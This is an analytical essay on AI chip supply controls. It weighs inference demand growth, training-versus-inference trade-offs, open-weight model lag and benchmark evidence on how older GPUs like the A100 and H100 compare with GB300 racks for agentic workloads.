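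In OpenAI's chart, as Willison (2026) describes it, the median researcher's spending was close to zero in February and around $150 in June and July, then climbed steeply. He guesses that the jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month.

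Researchers' use of agents is still a small part of a developer's total compute. If a thousand researchers averaged $2,000 a day, they would use about $730 million worth of inference a year. That is 1.5 percent of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026, and the true cost would be lower, since customer prices include a margin. If this use doubled every month, it would take up the entire budget in about six months. Growth has to slow before then, but agents could take a noticeable share of a developer's chips within a year or so.

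Agents also increase the demand for other kinds of compute. OpenAI found that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose with the use of agents and reached a record in August, although the company also had more chips than before. Many experiments are small training runs. When agents can write code at low cost and without breaks, an organisation can come up with more experiments than its chips can run. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

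### Demand for tokens and the capacity to serve them

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens the world could produce with the chips it had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considered Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which provide about 40 percent of the world's arithmetic capacity, and assumed they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. For each batch of requests, it calculated the time needed for the arithmetic and the time needed to move data in and out of memory. Well-designed software does both at once, so the slower of the two determines how long the batch takes. Epoch AI then adjusted the result to match 111 measurements on real hardware, and from these it estimated that chips achieve about 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak memory speed.

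The number of tokens the chips can write per second falls sharply as requests get longer. If users send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, the chips can write 20 billion tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens of input, they can write 6 billion, and with 128,000, 500 million. Agents tend to send long requests because they include a record of their earlier steps. A shift from chat to agents can therefore use up a fleet's capacity even if people read the same number of tokens.

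Epoch AI had to estimate demand from proxies. The newsletter Exponential View put total traffic at about 5 billion tokens a second, input and output combined. Another estimate started from the heaviest users, software engineers, who number about 30 million. Roughly 47 percent of them used AI every day in mid-2025. If all those daily users used it as intensively as staff at Meta or Apple reportedly may, they would want between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Existing chips could meet that whole range if requests were short, but only the bottom of it with the longest requests.

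Demand and capacity differ more in their growth rates than in their levels. Token traffic had been growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers, while Epoch AI expected the capacity to serve a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand that starts at a tenth of capacity catches up with it in a little over two years. Epoch AI later found that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, which is still slower than the growth in token traffic.

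The demand figures are weak evidence, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models that produce those tokens are. Some of the growth surely comes from price cuts and from small, cheap models, such as those that summarise search results. Tenfold growth in tokens could therefore mean much less than tenfold growth in demand for computation.

How companies use their chips is perhaps better evidence. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. In its amended filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. The short-term compute was significantly more expensive than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, and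 made up about half of its spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter. A company would be unlikely to pay such a premium if it had chips to spare.

Epoch AI predicted that a chip shortage would make tokens from large models more expensive, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Competition and more efficient models can lower token prices even while chips are scarce. The cuts came to less than 4 percent of the quarter's revenue, so they are only weak evidence against a shortage, but they suggest that customers are not yet paying more because of it.

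A new chip is more valuable during a shortage because it lets the operator serve customers who would otherwise go without, or return another chip to research. It adds nothing if the operator's existing chips stand idle part of the day. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, so training and serving customers already compete for the same machines. There was similar competition at OpenAI in August, when new security rules restricted work on its Astra models. The chips allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59 percent within a week, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity.

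This meets the condition Heim and Schneider's argument depends on, at least for the leading American companies. Suppose a country's installed chips meet all of its demand for inference when a cutoff begins. If demand grows tenfold over the next year, the same chips will meet only a tenth of it, even if none fail. Better software would raise that figure, and the country would presumably drop its least valuable tasks first, so it would lose less than nine tenths of the benefit. Its old chips would also become more valuable, giving their owners good reason to keep them running. But the country could not buy more chips, so each new task would displace another.

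### How much of the work needs one cluster

Work that only a large, closely connected cluster can do plausibly takes between 5 and 15 percent of a frontier developer's compute. If OpenAI spent half of its 2025 compute on research, and final training runs took a tenth of that, as they did in 2024, those runs used about 5 percent of the total. With MiniMax's higher share for final runs, the figure would be 11 percent. Part of each run went to generating rollouts, which doesn't need such a cluster, so the figure should be lower, but some experiments do need one, which raises it. The share could be lower now if serving has kept growing faster than research.

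Most of the other research compute goes to jobs that each still need fast links between their chips. An experiment on 500 chips doesn't work well if the chips are spread across five cities. But a developer can run a hundred such experiments in a hundred places, and can also serve customers from separate copies of a model in different places.

An annual average understates how large a training cluster has to be, because a run may last only a few months. OpenAI had about 390,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later, or roughly 900,000 on average if growth was steady. Five percent of that is 45,000 H100-equivalents running for a year. Fitting the same amount of computing into a single three-month run would take 180,000 H100-equivalents, closely connected. So a developer can do the great majority of its computing on scattered groups of chips and still need a very large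 cluster to train its next model.

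## What longer thinking and better software get from a fixed set of chips

For a small number of important tasks, longer thinking by an existing model is a good substitute for training a newer one. It works poorly for mass use because each task occupies chips for longer, and it can't supply knowledge or skills that the model lacks. The case against supply controls assumes that longer thinking can replace training. Without these limits, a country might stop training altogether and keep up with the frontier on the chips it already owns. Better software also gets more work out of old chips, though it does the same for new ones.

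### How extra computation improves an answer

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, treat both longer reasoning and repeated attempts as a random search through a network of skills the model has learned. Their equations reproduce a pattern common in experiments, in which each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same number of percentage points to accuracy. Each further gain of that size therefore takes ten times as much computation as the last.

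The value of separate attempts depends on whether anything can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and a program checks the results. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 63 percent after 100 attempts and 99 percent after 500. Without a checker to identify the right answer, the operator can take the most common one, but this helps only if the most common answer is right. If the model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, more attempts make the operator more likely to choose the wrong one. Mathematics and programming gain most from extra inference largely because they have proof checkers and program tests, and nothing comparable exists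 for legal advice or a business plan.

Search applies the same kind of checking to unfinished work. AlphaGo Zero's neural network estimated which moves a skilled player might choose from a given Go position and who would win. As Forethought describes, a search procedure called this network thousands of times to explore moves and countermoves, which made the combined system much stronger than the network alone. A language model can do something similar by extending several lines of reasoning and dropping the weak ones. This requires spotting weak lines early, which is much harder in an essay than in a board game.

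An agent can detect some of its failed steps from error messages. Agents that work for hours run into another limit, the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The model in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) had a window of 128,000 tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, it scored 51.4 percent when it had to stop at that limit. It scored 67.6 percent when the software cleared the record of earlier searches each time the window was nearly full, so that the model could continue. Running several separate attempts and choosing one did about as well but took many more steps.

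The UK AI Security Institute has measured how much models gain from having their answers checked. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six frontier models between 5 million and 30 million tokens for each run and let them submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25 percentage points if the model learned each time whether it was right, and by 9 points if it didn't. Even the 9 points overstate the practical gain, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, and a real user would not know which one to believe. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the feedback made no significant difference, perhaps because the models could run code to check their own work, or because there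 were only twelve problems.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter ones that together used the same number of tokens. The ten runs solved 61 percent of the Humanity's Last Exam questions between them, against 42 percent for the single run, again assuming someone could pick out the right answer. On FrontierMath and on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repairs, the difference was less than 3 percentage points. Newer models gained less than older ones from dividing the tokens among several runs, and several of the newer models did better on FrontierMath with a single long run. Hard problems therefore seem to increasingly require long chains of reasoning, for which fast chips are more useful than many slow ones.

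### The exchange rate between training and inference

In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson compared several ways of shifting computation between training and inference. Their rule of thumb, quoted in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, was that each method could cut computation on one side by about a factor of ten, but usually required ten to a hundred times as much on the other. Toby Ord based his rule on this estimate, counting a tenfold increase in inference as about a fivefold increase in pre-training (0.7 of a power of ten). *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord 2025), a revised version of his Forethought essay, adds that the gains often level off after inference has grown by a few powers of ten.

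The first reasoning models roughly fitted this pattern. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed around ten times as much pre-training to match o1, the company's first reasoning model, on three tests of science and mathematics. But o1 had also gone through more reinforcement learning, so only part of this gain came from longer thinking.

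*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates the trade-off between training and inference more directly, using public test results. It groups models by training compute and works out how many tokens each group needed to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. One group needed 111,300 tokens, and a group with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, which would agree almost exactly with Ord's rule. However, 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,300, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. On these figures, inference substitutes for training slightly better than the rule implies, and a tenfold increase in inference is worth about a sevenfold increase in training.

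A fixed stock of chips also limits operations more directly than tokens. A model with ten times the training compute usually has more parameters, so each of its tokens takes more operations. If its developer divided the increase evenly between a larger model and more text, it would have about three times as many parameters. The smaller model's 14-fold increase in tokens would then be less than a fivefold increase in operations. Some recent models differ much less in size than in training compute. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters for each token. At that ratio, the increase in operations would be about tenfold.

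So making up for a tenfold difference in training might take 5 to 27 times as much inference, with the 27 coming from Ord's rule. This range is rough, and most of it is based on one test. The training compute of most closed models is an estimate, and the best models in a group may score well because of better methods as well as more training.

The two gpt-oss models make a cleaner comparison because OpenAI released them on the same day. The larger one scored higher at every level of effort. It also gained about five times as many points as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer service. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model usually gained more on the harder tests, although each comparison uses only two levels of effort. If the pattern is real, the better-trained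 model's lead on hard tasks grows when both models think longer. Longer thinking would then be a poorer substitute for better training on the tasks where an actor held back by supply controls most needs it.

### Where the gains level off

On some tasks, models keep improving even at very large token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that ten times the usual token budget raised FrontierMath scores by about 12 points on average. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose about as much, but only when the budget increased from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. In a set of hacking exercises where the model has to find a hidden piece of text, all ten models they tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Continuing to try is worthwhile in these exercises because success is unmistakable.

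Extra tokens barely raised scores on other benchmarks. On HealthBench, which grades models' responses to medical conversations against criteria written by doctors, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added a third of a point. Nearly doubling the budget on SWE-Bench Pro, from 16 million to 30 million, added a similar amount. The institute used a deliberately simple set-up, so better tools might extend some of these gains.

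Other measurements show gains levelling off at very different points. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), the open-weight model Qwen3-235B showed no statistically significant improvement on search tasks beyond a budget of 112,000 tokens. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) tested 19 models and found that they stopped improving on easier mathematics at fewer than 10^16 operations, which an H100 can do in about 25 seconds. They kept improving for longer on harder tests, but no amount of inference enabled a model to solve problems that were beyond it. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns among the models from every half-year he examined. The budget at which scores peaked has generally grown over time, so an old model may not benefit from as much thinking as a new one.

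The formula for repeated attempts helps explain why a ceiling exists. An operator with a way to check answers can nearly always solve a problem that the model gets right once in a hundred attempts, but even a large stock of chips is little use if the model succeeds once in a billion attempts or never. McFadyen and colleagues found that later models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, while token savings on tasks the models could already solve were less consistent. In a simulated 32-step network attack, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress before it had used its 100 million tokens. The institute attributes this to the limit of the model's abilities.

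Knowledge is the clearest example of what longer thinking can't replace. A model can derive a formula it doesn't remember, but not the date of a treaty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates that the best models with 13 billion parameters can reach about 94 percent on the hardest problems in the MATH test, but only about 52 percent on MMLU-Pro, which requires broad knowledge.

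DeepSeek had less compute for training than its American rivals and used more tokens to make up for it. It built two versions of V3.2 and trained one of them, Speciale, with looser limits on the length of its reasoning. The table compares their scores with those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and gives the average number of tokens per answer in brackets.

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale |
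|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 95.0% (15,000) | 93.1% (16,000) | 96.0% (23,000) |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2708 (22,000) | 2386 (42,000) | 2701 (77,000) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.9% (8,000) | 82.4% (7,000) | 85.7% (16,000) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 37.7% (15,000) | 25.1% (21,000) | 30.6% (35,000) |

Speciale matched Gemini in programming contests by using three and a half times as many tokens. On the science and expert questions, it scored 6 or 7 points lower than Gemini despite using at least twice as many tokens. DeepSeek attributed its model's narrower knowledge to training with fewer operations, and planned to address this by scaling up pre-training.

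*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports the same pattern in two models. The smaller, Flash, uses 13 billion parameters for each token, and the larger, Pro, uses 49 billion. DeepSeek trained both on about the same amount of text, so Pro took nearly four times as much compute to train. With a larger thinking budget, Flash did about as well as Pro on reasoning tests, but it remained behind on knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks.

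Much of reinforcement learning is inference, which an actor can run on scattered chips. More reinforcement learning can help raise the ceiling, but only up to a point that depends on pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that a model that predicts its pre-training data better tends to reach a higher level after reinforcement learning.

### Fewer copies at higher effort

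Suppose a country's chips can run a million copies of a model at normal effort. If each copy uses 100 times as much computation on its task, the same chips can run only 10,000 copies. By Ord's rule, each of those copies performs as well as a model with about 25 times as much pre-training (10^(0.7 × 2)).

| Computation per task | Copies the stock can run | Equivalent increase in pre-training |
|---|---|---|
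| Normal | 1,000,000 | none |
| 10 times | 100,000 | 5 times |
| 100 times | 10,000 | 25 times |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 126 times |

At the bottom of Ord's range, a tenfold increase in inference is worth only a threefold increase in pre-training, so the 10,000 copies gain as much as they would from 9 times more pre-training. At the top of the range, they gain as much as they would from 100 times more. The table's last row is doubtful either way, because performance on many tasks levels off before that point. The number of copies would probably also fall faster than the table shows, because long chains of reasoning take up more memory.

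Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A country that stopped training would therefore have to multiply its effort per task by ten every year to offset the growth in others' training runs. It would have 10,000 copies that could match the frontier after two years and 1,000 after three. Its rivals would still have all their copies at normal effort, and could also raise the effort on their hardest tasks.

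But the country doesn't have to treat all its tasks alike. If it sets aside 1 percent of its chips for work at 100 times the normal effort, it gives up 10,000 ordinary copies to get 100 at the higher level, and can still run the other 990,000. This is well worth doing for someone with a hundred important problems. Ord points out that it could also increase some kinds of misuse, where an actor may need only a few good answers.

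Longer thinking saves less computation as the number of tasks grows, because the developer trains the model only once but the extra thinking is repeated for every task. Suppose that a larger training run takes an extra 9 × 10^24 operations and lets the imaginary 100-billion-parameter model answer some kinds of question with 5,000 fewer tokens. Each answer then takes 10^15 fewer operations, so the savings match the extra training after nine billion questions. A service with a billion such questions a day would reach that total in nine days. Someone with only ten thousand hard problems would use less computation by letting the model think longer. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* adds that training and thinking can replace each other only within a limited range, often a few powers of ten.

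DeepSeek had to make this choice with V3.2. Speciale, the more capable of its two versions, used far more tokens than Gemini. DeepSeek trained the official release under stricter limits on output length to reduce cost and delay, and accepted lower scores. A developer with many users and too few chips has good reason to shorten its model's reasoning, but the case against controls depends on longer reasoning.

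### Better software on the same chips

The usual measure of software progress is the price of reaching a given score. Epoch AI finds that this price has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score, and Ruiloba Portilla gives the median of these estimates as 50. He also calculated the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of tests, with the cheapest model at each level of performance, and found that it fell by a median factor of 73 a year. A weighted average of the same data gives a factor of 32,000, or 27 without one performance level that the very expensive o1 distorts. The price is clearly falling very fast, but the data can't support an exact figure.

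The owner of older chips gets only part of this benefit. Prices fall partly because sellers install newer chips or accept smaller margins, and neither makes an old chip faster. Much of the rest of the fall comes from smaller models that match the scores of earlier, larger ones. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models have been halving in size about every 15 months, relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. Developers shrink models because smaller ones cost less to run. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that a developer who expects to run many attempts at each task should go much further, training a smaller model on far more text than the usual formulas recommend. Old chips can run such a model well once someone has trained it.

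DeepSeek-V4 gives a better idea of what software alone can do. When a model writes a token, it reads stored data about all the previous tokens, and in a long task this data can fill much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek redesigned the model to compress the data and read only some of it. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that with a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27 percent as many operations per token and 10 percent as much stored data as V3.2, which DeepSeek had released only months earlier. The same chips could therefore produce up to 3.7 times as many tokens if arithmetic were the limit, or keep ten times as many long tasks in memory. The savings are much smaller for short requests.

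These gains compound quickly. Suppose software alone lets any chip do four times as much of a certain task each year as it did the year before. A country that loses a tenth of its chips annually and gets no new ones can then do 3.6 times as much of that task after one year and 13 times as much after two. If that task worries the government that imposed the controls, the controls have not prevented it.

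But the same software also runs on everyone else's chips. Without the cutoff, the country would have expanded its stock 2.5-fold each year and, after two years, could have done 100 times as much of the task as at the start. The old stock can do 13 percent of that. The share would be the same if software had not improved, because better software multiplies the output of both stocks by the same factor.

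Better software may even favour the side with newer chips. DeepSeek-V4 stores most of its parameters as 4-bit numbers, which saves memory on any chip. This did not speed up arithmetic on the hardware of the time, but DeepSeek expects that future chips could run these operations about a third more efficiently. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference has grown faster than its arithmetic capacity, which also suggests an advantage for newer chips.

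### The lag of open-weight models

Gains from better software cancel out only if both sides get them at the same time. An owner of old chips who trains no models has to wait for someone to release a better model, and estimates of that wait differ considerably.

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on its index of general capabilities since January 2026. The average gap was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI notes that it had widened slightly since October 2025. DeepSeek thought its own V4 was three to six months behind in reasoning. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the larger V4 model in April and put the lag at about eight months (CAISI, 2026).

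The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, V4 looked about as good as models that were two months old. CAISI included private tests, which only a small group had seen. On one of these, which involves rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On competition mathematics, V4 was within 3 points of GPT-5.5. Across all of CAISI's tests, the odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high for GPT-5.5 as for V4. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern over 17 tests, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't tune their models to them.

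Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated the lag at four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In July, the institute and CAISI had tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and found it significantly below the most recent frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

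Longer thinking can make up for some of this. Suppose that each year the frontier's training compute grows fivefold and better methods make each operation three times as effective, within the range of two to six that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite. By Ord's rule, the owner of an old stock of chips would need about 4 times as much inference per task to make up for a four-month lag, and about 13 times as much for an eight-month lag. That is practical for important work, whereas using a model several years old to match the frontier would take far more inference.

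It also depends on the supply of new open-weight models. Several of the strongest come from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, Chinese companies that need chips for training. If controls slowed their training, the lag would grow for everyone who relies on their models, and owners of old chips would need more thinking per task for each additional month of lag.

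## Whether older chips can do the work

Longer thinking and better software only help someone whose chips can run the model. The third premise of the case against supply controls is that older chips are good enough for inference. They are in one sense, because a server of eight A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020, can hold a trillion-parameter model and write answers faster than anyone reads. But capacity for long agent tasks has grown much faster from one generation of chips to the next than memory speed or 8-bit arithmetic. On those tasks, one recent GB300 chip may do as much work as 25 H100s.

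### Reading a request and writing the answer

Engineers call reading a request "prefill" and writing the answer "decoding". During prefill the model stores some intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. These results are called the key-value cache, or "stored context" here. During decoding the chips have to fetch both the stored context and the model's parameters from memory for every new token.

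Epoch AI has calculated how long prefill and decoding take for the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 linked GB200 chips. At 4 bits, or half a byte, each, the model's parameters fill 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so reading all the parameters once takes 0.87 milliseconds. Each token uses only 32 billion of them, but different tokens need different ones, so a busy system reads nearly all of them on every pass.

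Suppose the rack is handling 50 requests of 8,000 tokens each. In prefill, a single pass through the weights serves all 400,000 tokens. The arithmetic takes about 50 milliseconds and moving the data takes only about 0.9 milliseconds, so arithmetic speed is the limit. In decoding, each pass produces only one token per request. The arithmetic then takes about 0.02 milliseconds, and the chips spend the rest of the 0.9 milliseconds waiting for memory.

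Serving more users with each pass, which engineers call batching, adds very little time until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. On this rack, that happens at about 870 conversations if requests are 8,000 tokens long, but at only 130 if they are 25,000 tokens long, because processing long requests takes much more arithmetic.

Larger batches also make each user wait longer. MLCommons, an industry body that runs benchmarks, published results in November for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest rack. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two of these results. With five requests at once, the system generated 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it generated 48,929 tokens a second, but each user got only 32, and for one request in ten the first token took more than nine seconds. A chip's output figure is therefore hard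 to interpret without the response speed.

For long tasks, the stored context becomes the main difficulty. Even with Kimi K2.6's compression, it takes about 35 kilobytes per token, or 280 megabytes for an 8,000-token request and 4.5 gigabytes for an agent with a 128,000-token record. The stored context for a hundred such agents takes almost as much memory as the model itself, and the chips have to reread all of it for each round of new tokens.

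Several chips have to share a 500-gigabyte model, so the speed of the links between them matters too. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists a link speed of 450 gigabytes a second between the eight H100s in a server. Each chip's connection to other servers carries 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) a second, one-ninth as much. In the GB200 and GB300 racks, all 72 chips are linked at 900 gigabytes a second.

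### A trillion parameters on eight A100s

An A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read about 2 terabytes a second. Eight of them have 640 gigabytes. The weights take up 500, which leaves 140 for stored context, minus what the software uses. Together the eight chips read 16.3 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes 31 milliseconds, which allows about 33 tokens a second for each conversation.

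Old chips compare well with new ones on memory speed alone. An A100 has 61 percent of the memory speed of an H100, and an H200 has 60 percent of the memory speed of its successor, the B200. Estimates like Somala's, that a chip one generation old keeps 60 to 70 percent of its usefulness for inference, probably come from these ratios. Memory speed per watt of rated power has barely improved, from about 5.1 gigabytes a second for the A100 to about 5.7 for the GB300, two generations later.

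Real systems are slower than this. Epoch AI estimates that chips reach about 30 percent of their peak memory speed, which would bring the A100 server down to 10 tokens a second. Operators can recover most of the loss with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this makes decoding about three times faster, which would bring the server back up to 29 tokens a second. That is a little below the 35 that Epoch AI takes as the minimum users will accept, though a much lower speed is enough for jobs that run overnight.

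To compare the A100 server with newer systems, suppose each system has to write 25 tokens a second for every agent, and each agent has 128,000 tokens of stored context. With three tokens per pass, a pass can take 120 milliseconds. In that time the A100 server can read 587 gigabytes, which covers the weights and the context of 19 agents. A server of eight H100s could read 965 gigabytes, but it has only 640 gigabytes of memory, which runs out at 31 agents. A rack of 72 GB300s also runs out of memory before it runs out of time, at about 4,300 agents.

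| | Eight A100s | Eight H100s | 72 GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 640 GB | 640 GB | 20,020 GB |
| Memory left after loading the model | 140 GB | 140 GB | 19,520 GB |
| Memory speed per chip | 2.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Long agent tasks at 25 tokens a second | 19 | 31 | about 4,300 |
| Long agent tasks per chip | 2.4 | 3.9 | 60 |

The GB300 has four times the memory speed of the A100 but handles 25 times as many agents. Much of the difference comes from how many copies of the model each system stores. Seventy-two A100s in nine separate servers hold nine copies, which take up 4.5 of their 5.8 terabytes of memory. The GB300 rack holds one copy, which leaves 97 percent of its memory free for the agents.

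An owner of A100s could spread a single copy over all nine servers. That would leave 5.3 terabytes for stored context, more than a quarter of what the rack has, but the chips would have to exchange intermediate results over the slower links between servers. A good part of old chips' disadvantage therefore comes from how their owners connected them. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), by the venture capital firm Wing, gives an example measured by SemiAnalysis, in which a B200 chip serving the model DeepSeek R1 wrote 941 tokens a second in an ordinary eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack.

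The table is only a rough guide. A server with few conversations doesn't need every parameter on every pass, which would help the A100s somewhat. The table also leaves out prefill, the computation needed to process new input. Quilici and colleagues report that more than 95 percent of the input in their recorded coding sessions was text the system had already processed, but the rest still needs prefill. If each turn adds about 6,000 tokens and produces 1,000, the GB300s would reach their computing limit before their memory limit, and could handle perhaps a third fewer agents than the table shows.

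The A100s' slow arithmetic is a bigger problem if they can't keep an agent's context in memory. An agent pauses while a program or test runs, and a server with little free memory may have to delete the agent's context to make room for another's. When the agent resumes, the server has to process the whole context again. For 128,000 tokens, that takes roughly 3 × 10^16 operations. At 65 percent of peak speed, this would occupy one GB300 for about 9 seconds, one H100 for 22 and one A100 for 140. The eight A100s together would need about 18 seconds before they could generate any tokens, and an agent may take hundreds of turns.

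Even recent hardware repeats work when stored context is deleted. WEKA, a data storage company, and Nebius, a cloud provider, ran 512 coding sessions for eight hours on a server with eight B300s. According to Nexithon Technologies, 60 percent of the prefill work went to text the system had already processed in the same session. When they kept the stored context on flash drives instead of deleting it, the server produced 3.7 times as many tokens per hour. WEKA sells such storage, so it had an interest in the result. Owners of older servers could use the same method and might gain even more from it.

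The size of the model matters as much as the length of the task. At 4 bits per parameter, a server with eight A100s can hold at most 1.28 trillion parameters, and the best open-weight models are already larger. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so they need at least three A100 servers but only 7 percent of the memory in a GB300 rack. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs only about 60 gigabytes and fits on a single A100. With a model of that size and short requests, the chips don't have to exchange data, and the comparison by memory speed is about right.

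Old chips are also at a disadvantage when one long chain of reasoning has to finish soon. At 25 tokens a second, a million tokens take 11 hours. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that specialised software has reached 500 tokens a second for a single user on one B200 server, with a 744-billion-parameter model, which would cut the time to 33 minutes. An A100 server could also exceed 25 tokens a second if it served fewer users, but it would lose much of its total output. Newer chips have no advantage in memory latency, the delay before data begins to arrive, which has not improved between generations and matters most at very high speeds.

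### What the benchmarks measured

SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark called InferenceX, which serves real models on real hardware. *About InferenceX* explains that the benchmark records how many tokens each chip handles at a given response speed, and calculates the cost per token from what the chips cost to own or rent. Its AgentX tests replay the pattern of recorded coding sessions, including the pauses and the extra agents that a main agent starts. InferenceX covers the A100, but when Quilici and colleagues launched AgentX in August, the oldest Nvidia data-centre chip they listed was the H200, which has more and faster memory than the H100. The gap between a new chip and an A100 should therefore be wider than the gaps measured in AgentX.

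The performance gap between the two newest generations in these results depends on the model. On GLM 5.3, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, SemiAnalysis measured 14,234 tokens a second for each GB200 and 16,586 for each GB300, when every user received 135 tokens a second. (These totals probably include input tokens.) Both chips cost about $0.04 per million tokens, with the older GB200 slightly cheaper. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has more than twice as many parameters, SemiAnalysis found that the GB300 reached up to 2.83 times the GB200's throughput. The two chips have the same memory speed and 8-bit arithmetic speed, but the GB300 has 50 percent more memory, and SemiAnalysis attributes the difference to that.

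The gap to the H200 is much larger. According to NVIDIA's own analysis of the AgentX results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the GB300 rack has up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of an H200 server and costs as little as a tenth as much per token. In another test of coding agents, described in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, each GB300 supported 57.5 agents at once, compared with 1.4 for each H200.

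| Comparison | Model or workload | Measure | Advantage of the first system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 rack and GB200 rack | GLM 5.3, coding agents | Tokens per chip | 1.2 times |
| GB300 rack and GB200 rack | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 8,000-token requests | Throughput | up to 2.8 times |
| B200 in a 72-chip rack and in an 8-chip server | DeepSeek R1 | Tokens per chip | 4.4 times |
| GB300 rack and H200 server | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, coding agents | Tokens per megawatt | up to 15 times |
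| GB300 rack and H200 server | Coding agents | Agents per megawatt | 24 times |
| GB300 rack and H200 server | Coding agents | Agents per chip | 41 times |

The last three rows come from Nvidia or from results it promotes, and Nvidia has good reason to pick a response speed that favors its new product. High speeds especially favor new chips, because an old chip can reach them only by serving very few users. At 152 tokens a second per user on GLM 5.3, SemiAnalysis has a result for the GB300 but none for the H200. For an owner who accepts 20 tokens a second, the gap between old and new chips is probably smaller than in these rows.

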